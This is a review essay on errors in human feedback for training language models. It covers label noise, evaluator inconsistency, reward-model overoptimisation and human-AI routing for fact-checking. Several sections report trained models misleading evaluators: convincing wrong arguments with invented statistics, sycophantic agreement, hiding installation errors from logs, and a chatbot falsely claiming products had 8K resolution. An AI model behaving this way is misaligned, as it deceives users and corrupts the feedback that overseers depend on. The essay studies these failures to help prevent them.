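Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how many labels are wrong in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who judged | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI raters | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI rater | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
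| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab is an open-source program that looks for labels that conflict with the rest of a dataset. A classifier learns from part of the data and predicts the labels of examples it has not seen. If it predicts a label different from the existing one with enough confidence, the program flags the example.

A flagged label is therefore unusual but not necessarily wrong. On hard material, the classifier may be mistaken instead. If most evaluators prefer confident falsehoods, the classifier will learn to predict that preference, and the program may flag the few labels that favour accurate answers.

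The very high figures may also reflect how Pan and colleagues set up the problem. They score each answer on its own, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one will then look like a labelling error. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset also combines two sets of instructions. Some evaluators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, so a refusal could rightly win under one instruction and lose under the other.

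Deleting flagged labels automatically would be risky. Pan and colleagues' training method leaves out a share of the data equal to the estimated error rate, which for HH-RLHF would be nearly two-fifths. An expert could first check a random sample of the flagged labels to see how many are really errors.

### When disagreement is not error

All these methods assume that each item has a right answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the people giving the feedback often have no settled preference. They draw on a 1964 study of political opinion by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

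Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset of opinions on AI answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help.

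They also studied PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

It is less clear how often such inconsistency means that a person has no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences formed on the spot, such as a view on whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. These are percentages of cases selected for inconsistency, not of all feedback.

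These inconsistencies don't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the evaluators gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half. Part of that gap could come from the scale itself, since a person who rates almost everything close to 100 will look very consistent. Removing the inconsistent evaluators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

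Other disagreements are stable because people want different things or understand the question differently. One evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give the same answers if asked again, so repeating a question can show that an evaluator has no settled preference, but not that two evaluators interpreted it differently. The developer has to ask them for their reasons to find that out. She can clarify the instruction if they understood it differently, but if they understood it the same way and still disagree, there may be no error to correct.

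In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that choosing a single winning answer hides others that people consider valid. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on local questions. Three people judged each prompt's three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support.

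The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted each answer independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that people often accept several answers when the form allows it. Their written reasons are better evidence that they had different valid viewpoints in mind. For example, some accepted an answer about the use of Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business custom.

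### What pooling does to differing preferences

A standard reward model combines everyone's comparisons without information about who made them or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity or instructions.

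One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from high-income families. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, and gain 1 unit of benefit each when it is left out. The other 20% gain 10 units each from hearing about it. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit across all users (2 units against 0.8), but people prefer the answer without it 80% of the time, so the reward model scores that answer higher.

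Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and with every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others, averaged over all the others:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b)$$

The winner under this rule may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each alternative. B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody puts B last. But the rule also gives evaluators a reason to lie. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

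Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that people disagreed about the answer or judged it by different standards. The developer can examine such answers, or train the AI model to avoid them by using a score near the bottom of each answer's range as the reward.

They tested this on HH-RLHF with jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of instructions scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A reward model that used the low end of the range did so on 13%, though accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The test didn't measure the behaviour of a chatbot trained with these reward models.

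The range doesn't show why people disagree, though, because careless errors widen it as much as differing values do. The developer still needs to know who gave each judgement and why. Using the low end also gives a lot of influence to a small group that strongly dislikes an answer. That is desirable when the answer explains how to make a weapon, but on a political question it may reward evasive answers.

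Researchers have also proposed training a separate reward model for each group and protecting the worst-served group, or adapting the AI model to each user. Chua and colleagues object that these approaches can still end up with one answer per prompt. They would keep the whole set of acceptable answers, but don't offer a training method for doing so.

### Changes within one evaluator

An evaluator's standards can change during a long shift. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the Dawid–Skene method assumes each evaluator's behaviour stays constant. The method therefore cannot detect such a change, and a tired evaluator who starts accepting everything in the afternoon will look as if they were moderately unreliable all day.

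Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress can also push many evaluators in the same direction. They propose that people who work for long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper contains a hypothesis and a method for auditing it, but no preference data. They rely on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, and acknowledge there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers.

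Their arithmetic shows why averaging would not remove such a shift. If a fraction $f$ of judgements come from evaluators under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall preference rate rises by $f\delta$. If $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, a rate of 50% rises to 53%, however many judgements the developer collects.

Similar working conditions can also make evaluators' errors resemble each other, so that a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. For groups of $n$ evaluators whose judgements have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of independent evaluators is

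$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 evaluators are in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent evaluators. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured the correlation among people who do this work.

To audit a dataset, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for preferences that drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and for evaluators whose preferences change at the same time. They would also check whether a change in the instructions, the topics or the AI model could explain the drift. The audit requires timestamps, and detecting changes within one person also requires evaluator identities. A developer who is still collecting data can test for drift more directly by repeating some items early and late in a shift. Including items with gold labels would show whether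 the later answers are less accurate or just different.

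## How training exploits evaluators' mistakes

When evaluators judge a fixed set of outputs, their mistakes affect only those outputs. Training shifts a model's outputs towards whatever scores well, including wrong outputs that evaluators tend to accept. This leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and evaluators accept 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, they accept 45 correct and 10 wrong, so the approval rate is 55% and 18% of accepted outputs are wrong. Now suppose that after training, half the outputs are still correct, but the wrong ones are more convincing and evaluators accept 40% of them. The approval rate rises to 65%, and 31% of accepted outputs are wrong. A developer who looks only at the approval rate would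 think the model had improved, although evaluators now accept twice as many wrong outputs.

### Why shared errors do more harm than noise

Random mistakes make training less efficient but don't usually send it in the wrong direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals an answer's true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

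$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Answers with higher scores are still better on average, but only by half the difference in scores.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on comparisons in which random noise made 33.6% of the labels wrong. The quality of the selected answers still improved with more data, following the same kind of curve as without noise. But the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it mostly affected pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm. The result doesn't apply to evaluators who consistently prefer a bad answer to a good one.

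A shared bias is worse because training can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, where $\beta$ is again the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose 20% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake and the rest correct it, and evaluators prefer the endorsing answers 55% of the time. The reward model then scores those answers about 0.2 points higher. Training raises their share from 20% to about 40% with $\beta=0.2$, and to 93% with $\beta=0.05$. A bias that is hard to notice in individual judgements can therefore show up in most of the trained model's answers.

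### Over-optimising the reward model

The reward model adds errors of its own, because it only imitates the evaluators. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a developer optimises too hard against a reward model. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of them to train smaller reward models.

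They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward followed

$$G(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

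where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far outputs have moved from the original model's. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and has disappeared by $d=a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may give high scores to answers far too long to be useful. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

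Aouad and colleagues estimate how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $M$ the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(K,\log M)}$$

Raising $K$ much above $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles $\log M$, so under this formula the achievable gain rises by only about 40%. The experiments also used a large reward model in place of people. Their results closely fitted the predicted dependence on $M$, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

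Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

A developer can collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, so the reward model learns about the new kinds of output. But this won't correct the evaluators' own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave those errors out, because the gold reward is correct by definition.

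### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **QuALITY** asks questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several people without a time limit had established the correct answer.
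- **APPS** is a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's unit tests, of which there were 34 on average.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one for each task. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in APPS.

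They then asked people to judge 250 questions per task, without saying whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF. The 35 evaluators for QuALITY, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 evaluators for APPS were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All evaluators had passed a training round that removed careless ones, and they earned more for correct judgements.

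| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators did worse than chance when judging the model trained with the task-specific reward. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

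The evaluators' explanations help show how RLHF changed the model's outputs. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One wrong program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily find its error. The evaluators had to find such errors alone, whereas in a debate an opposing model would have had an incentive to point them out.

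Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after RLHF. Lower effort alone doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness instead of the imperfect ones. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem. No one instructed the models to mislead, but convincing errors earned the same reward as correct work.

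The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models were small, the evaluators had little time, and the programming reward used only two of the tests, whereas a developer with a full test suite would use more. The listed training inputs for QuALITY include the question and the answer options but not the passage. If the model couldn't read the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and the easiest way to raise its score was to make better arguments.

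The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Their probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Evaluators may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same false belief.

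Shapira and colleagues show that the important comparisons are between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ over these pairs is positive, where $p$ is the chance that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer.

This average can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose evaluators prefer agreement 60% of the time on nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% on the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer is obviously dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average is slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction on average. The average predicts the effect of weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation the few highest-scoring answers matter most.

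To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Optimising against these reward models with best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

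One paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. It proves that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. The paper doesn't test the penalty in training, and the method requires the developer to detect both agreement and false beliefs. On hard material, the developer may not know which beliefs are false.

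On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so their exact contribution is uncertain.

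OpenAI's tests before release also relied on what users liked. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. It later promised to add such a test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

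### When evaluators see only part of the work

Even a careful evaluator can reward bad behaviour if she doesn't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The evaluator sees only the log, so if it shows no errors, she has to guess whether none occurred or the assistant hid them.

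Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the evaluator thinks 80% of clean logs come from successful installations, she values a clean log at $0.8\times5+0.2\times(-2)=3.6$, compared with −1 for a visible error. Training then rewards the assistant for hiding errors, although hiding one lowers the true value from −1 to −2. The incentive disappears only if she thinks at most one in seven clean logs comes from a successful installation.

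Lang and colleagues describe two faults, deceptive inflation and overjustification. Deceptive inflation is when the model makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, the model gives up some real performance to make a good impression. It might, for example, fill the log with unnecessary detail to reassure a sceptical evaluator. They prove that if the evaluator sees the same thing whenever the same events occur, and RLHF doesn't produce the best possible behaviour, the resulting model shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of the same feedback wouldn't help.

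One possible remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat their approval as evidence that they valued grasping, and reward real grasps instead.

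In their model, the evaluator's score for an observation $o$ is

$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{\omega}e_\omega(o)\,r_\omega$$

where $e_\omega(o)$ is how strongly she believes that feature $\omega$ is present, and $r_\omega$ is how much she values it. The developer knows the beliefs and tries to work out the values. Suppose the features are "the software is installed" and "the user's settings are intact". If a log convinces the evaluator of both and she gives it 5 points, the two values add up to 5, but the developer can't tell how they divide. If another log convinces her that the software is installed but the settings are lost, and she gives it 3, the values must be 3 and 2. Without observations that separate the features, the ambiguity remains.

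Nobody can write down all of an evaluator's beliefs, so Lang and Forré allow a less exact model of them, as long as it can represent everything an exact model could. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this. The approach works better for hidden events than for difficult judgements. A developer may learn that an evaluator values correct proofs and mistook a flawed proof for a correct one, but the developer still needs a way to tell which proofs are correct.

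### Collecting feedback after the consequences

The developer can also ask for feedback after the evaluator has seen what the output led to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with shopping chatbots. A customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot could see features of the three available products that were hidden from the customer. Buying a product that met the requirement scored between 0 and 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1.

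A larger language model played the customers and gave the feedback. When this model judged the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the true score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did.

The researchers then simulated the purchase and showed the evaluator whether the product met the requirement before asking for feedback. With this method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, both satisfaction and the true score rose. The chatbot no longer gained by making false promises, because the simulated outcome depended on the product, not on the chatbot's claims about it. A study with human users also found that the method improved outcomes and satisfaction.

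The method depends on an accurate simulation. In the shop, a table of features shows whether a television meets the requirement, but a developer has no such table for the long-term effects of a new drug or a mistaken safety finding. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't give the chatbot an incentive to lie, because those errors don't depend on what it says. But the chatbot does influence what the customer buys, so it could still learn to recommend products that the simulation overrates.

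### Warning signs during training

Rising approval alone doesn't show that a model is improving. In the example at the start, approval rose from 55% to 65% because wrong outputs became more convincing. It would also have reached 65% if evaluators' error rates had stayed the same and correctness had risen from 50% to 64%. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to check a random sample of outputs against gold labels before and after training. If approval rises more than the change in correctness can explain, the model may be exploiting the evaluators' mistakes.

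A rising false positive rate is another warning sign, but it can also accompany real progress. Suppose 50 of every 100 outputs are wrong. Evaluators reject the 25 that are obviously wrong and accept 10 of the 25 subtler ones, so the false positive rate is 20%. If training corrects all the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the rate doubles to 40%, but evaluators still accept only 10 wrong outputs per 100. In the first example, where training makes errors more convincing without improving correctness, that number rises from 10 to 20. The developer should therefore track accepted errors per 100 outputs alongside the false positive rate. She can also compare outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did.

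The audit doesn't have to be very large to detect a big change. The developer needs about 80 wrong outputs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. If half of all outputs are wrong, the developer must audit about 160 from each version. The auditors need more time, expertise or access to the evidence than the ordinary evaluators have, or they may accept the same errors.

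## Dividing the work between human evaluators and AI raters

An AI rater can judge all of a model's outputs, but people have time for only a few, so a developer who uses both has to decide which cases to give to people. One method is to accept the AI rater's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and send the remaining cases to people. If the AI rater is unsure about seven of the 50 claims in a literature review, an evaluator with one hour can spend more than eight minutes on each of them.

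### When routing improves accuracy

Compared with using the AI rater alone, routing changes accuracy by

$$q\,(h-a)$$

where $q$ is the share of cases that go to people, $h$ is people's accuracy on those cases and $a$ is the AI rater's accuracy on them. People's accuracy on the other cases makes no difference, so evaluators who do worse than the AI rater overall can still improve the result.

Routing cases between people and an AI rater works only if people are more accurate than the rater on the cases where its confidence is low. The rater's confidence also has to be calibrated, so that verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and it has to vary between cases. If a rater reports 88% confidence in every verdict and is right 88% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the developer can't use its confidence to choose which cases to send to people.

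### A fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

The researchers trained the AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims did.

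The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that failed an automatic format check, leaving an average of about 33 per sentence. The rater's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the rater's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

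The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of ordinary evaluators was right on 80.6%. The researchers then accepted the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote on the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Combined accuracy was 89.3%, 1.6 points higher than the AI rater alone. This gain matches the formula, since the evaluators judged 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them.

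The gain over the AI rater alone was statistically significant, but it is probably a little overstated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Routing also beat the AI rater at a range of other thresholds up to 0.74, so the gain is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of threshold.

A developer can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold before the test. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did this, in which a cheap AI rater called JEV passed uncertain cases to a stronger model, GPT-6, instead of to people. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, JEV passed 31% to GPT-6, and the two together were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The study also found that about 100 labelled examples from a new task were enough to set a reasonably safe threshold if the developer used a cautious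 estimate of accuracy. The risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was then about 5%, compared with about 45% when the developer used the best guess.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

The AI rater's work might also help people judge the 280 uncertain sentences. But they may over-rely on it, accepting its judgement where it is wrong and they would have done better alone. This risk is greater on these sentences because the AI rater gets about two in five of them wrong.

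Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. Some groups saw either the AI rater's search results alone or those results with the quotations it had selected. Others saw combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Another group saw two opposing arguments, as in a short debate. Every form of assistance made people slower.

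The table gives the accuracy of individual evaluators on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

| What evaluators saw | All sentences | AI rater right | AI rater wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the rater was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the overall change was small and not statistically significant. Also showing the rater's confidence didn't prevent this over-reliance, and neither did warning people that the verdict could be wrong.

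Showing people only the search results and quoted evidence was the one form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI rater was right and did no measurable harm when the rater was wrong. A likely reason is that an accurate quotation is useful even when the AI rater draws the wrong conclusion from it. The search results alone made little difference, so the selection of quotations seems to have mattered. The opposing arguments didn't cause over-reliance either, but people who saw them were no more accurate than people without assistance, perhaps because they had so much to read.

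Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. In a further test, the researchers offered to double evaluators' hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct. Unassisted evaluators did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much.

The researchers then collected more judgements with evidence-only assistance and took a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy on all 1,918 to 91.3%.

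### How practice removed the benefit

Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice. The evidence-only run was open to people who had taken part in the earlier experiments, while the 89.3% came from the first round of unassisted judgements. The comparison between separate groups is better evidence that the assistance helped, because those groups worked at the same time and shared no members.

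In a later round, evaluators from the same pool had an individual accuracy of 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences without assistance, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%. Evidence-only assistance raised this only to 90.5%, and the assistance no longer significantly improved people's accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

Once evaluators had practised, the fuller assistance made them less accurate. On the 280 sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time on their own and 70.0% when they saw the AI rater's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. A developer who tests assistance on new evaluators therefore can't assume that it will still help them a few months later. She can keep a small unassisted group for comparison and withdraw the assistance if that group becomes as accurate as the assisted one.

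### Why teams often do worse than their better member

People usually perform better with AI help than without it, but often worse than the AI system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Human-AI teams did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$).

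Teams of people and AI beat either working alone when the people were more accurate than the AI system ($g=0.46$), but did worse than the AI system alone when it was more accurate ($g=-0.54$).

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. If the AI system is right with probability $a$, and the person gives the right answer with probability $u$ when it is right and $v$ when it is wrong, the team's accuracy is

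$$a\,u+(1-a)\,v$$

The team is more accurate than the AI system alone only if the person corrects more errors, $(1-a)v$, than she introduces, $a(1-u)$. If the AI system is right 90% of the time and she spoils 5% of its correct answers, those mistakes lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so she has to correct 45% of its errors to break even.

This also explains why assistance is more promising after routing. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time. People with evidence lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy by misjudging sentences the AI rater had right, but gained 25.3 points by correcting its errors. On the full set, assisted people didn't beat the AI rater, because it was nearly always right when its confidence was high.

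Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI system. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In one task, the AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, which is barely better than guessing. Together they reached 69%. In another task, classifying birds, the AI system was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and together they reached 90%. Their explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it directly.

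The same pattern appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found that human-AI teams did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone ($g=-0.35$). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. This second comparison rests on 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

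Unlike in most of these experiments, the person and the AI rater judge different cases in routing. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments gave people and AI systems separate parts of a task. The average result of those three was positive ($g=0.22$), but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer analysis found better results where people and AI systems divided the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

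### Attempts to repeat the gain on other tasks

Two follow-up studies found much less benefit from routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions involving specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

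People often failed to beat the AI model where it was unsure. On a set of its least confident answers, GPT-5-mini was right 37.7% of the time, while unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time. Some of these questions needed expert knowledge that the participants didn't have, so questions that were hard for the model were usually hard for them too. Experts might have produced a larger gain.

Shi and colleagues distinguish the accuracy gain that is possible from the gain a routing rule achieves. On their safety-related questions, only people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 15.5%. A perfect rule would choose the right answer whenever either had it, raising accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. A real rule improves on Sonnet only if it sends people more items from the first group than from the second.

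None of the rules did this consistently. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of assistance, among other choices. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or the AI model alone, whichever was better. The people and the model made different mistakes, but the confidence measures weren't good enough to show whose answer to use.

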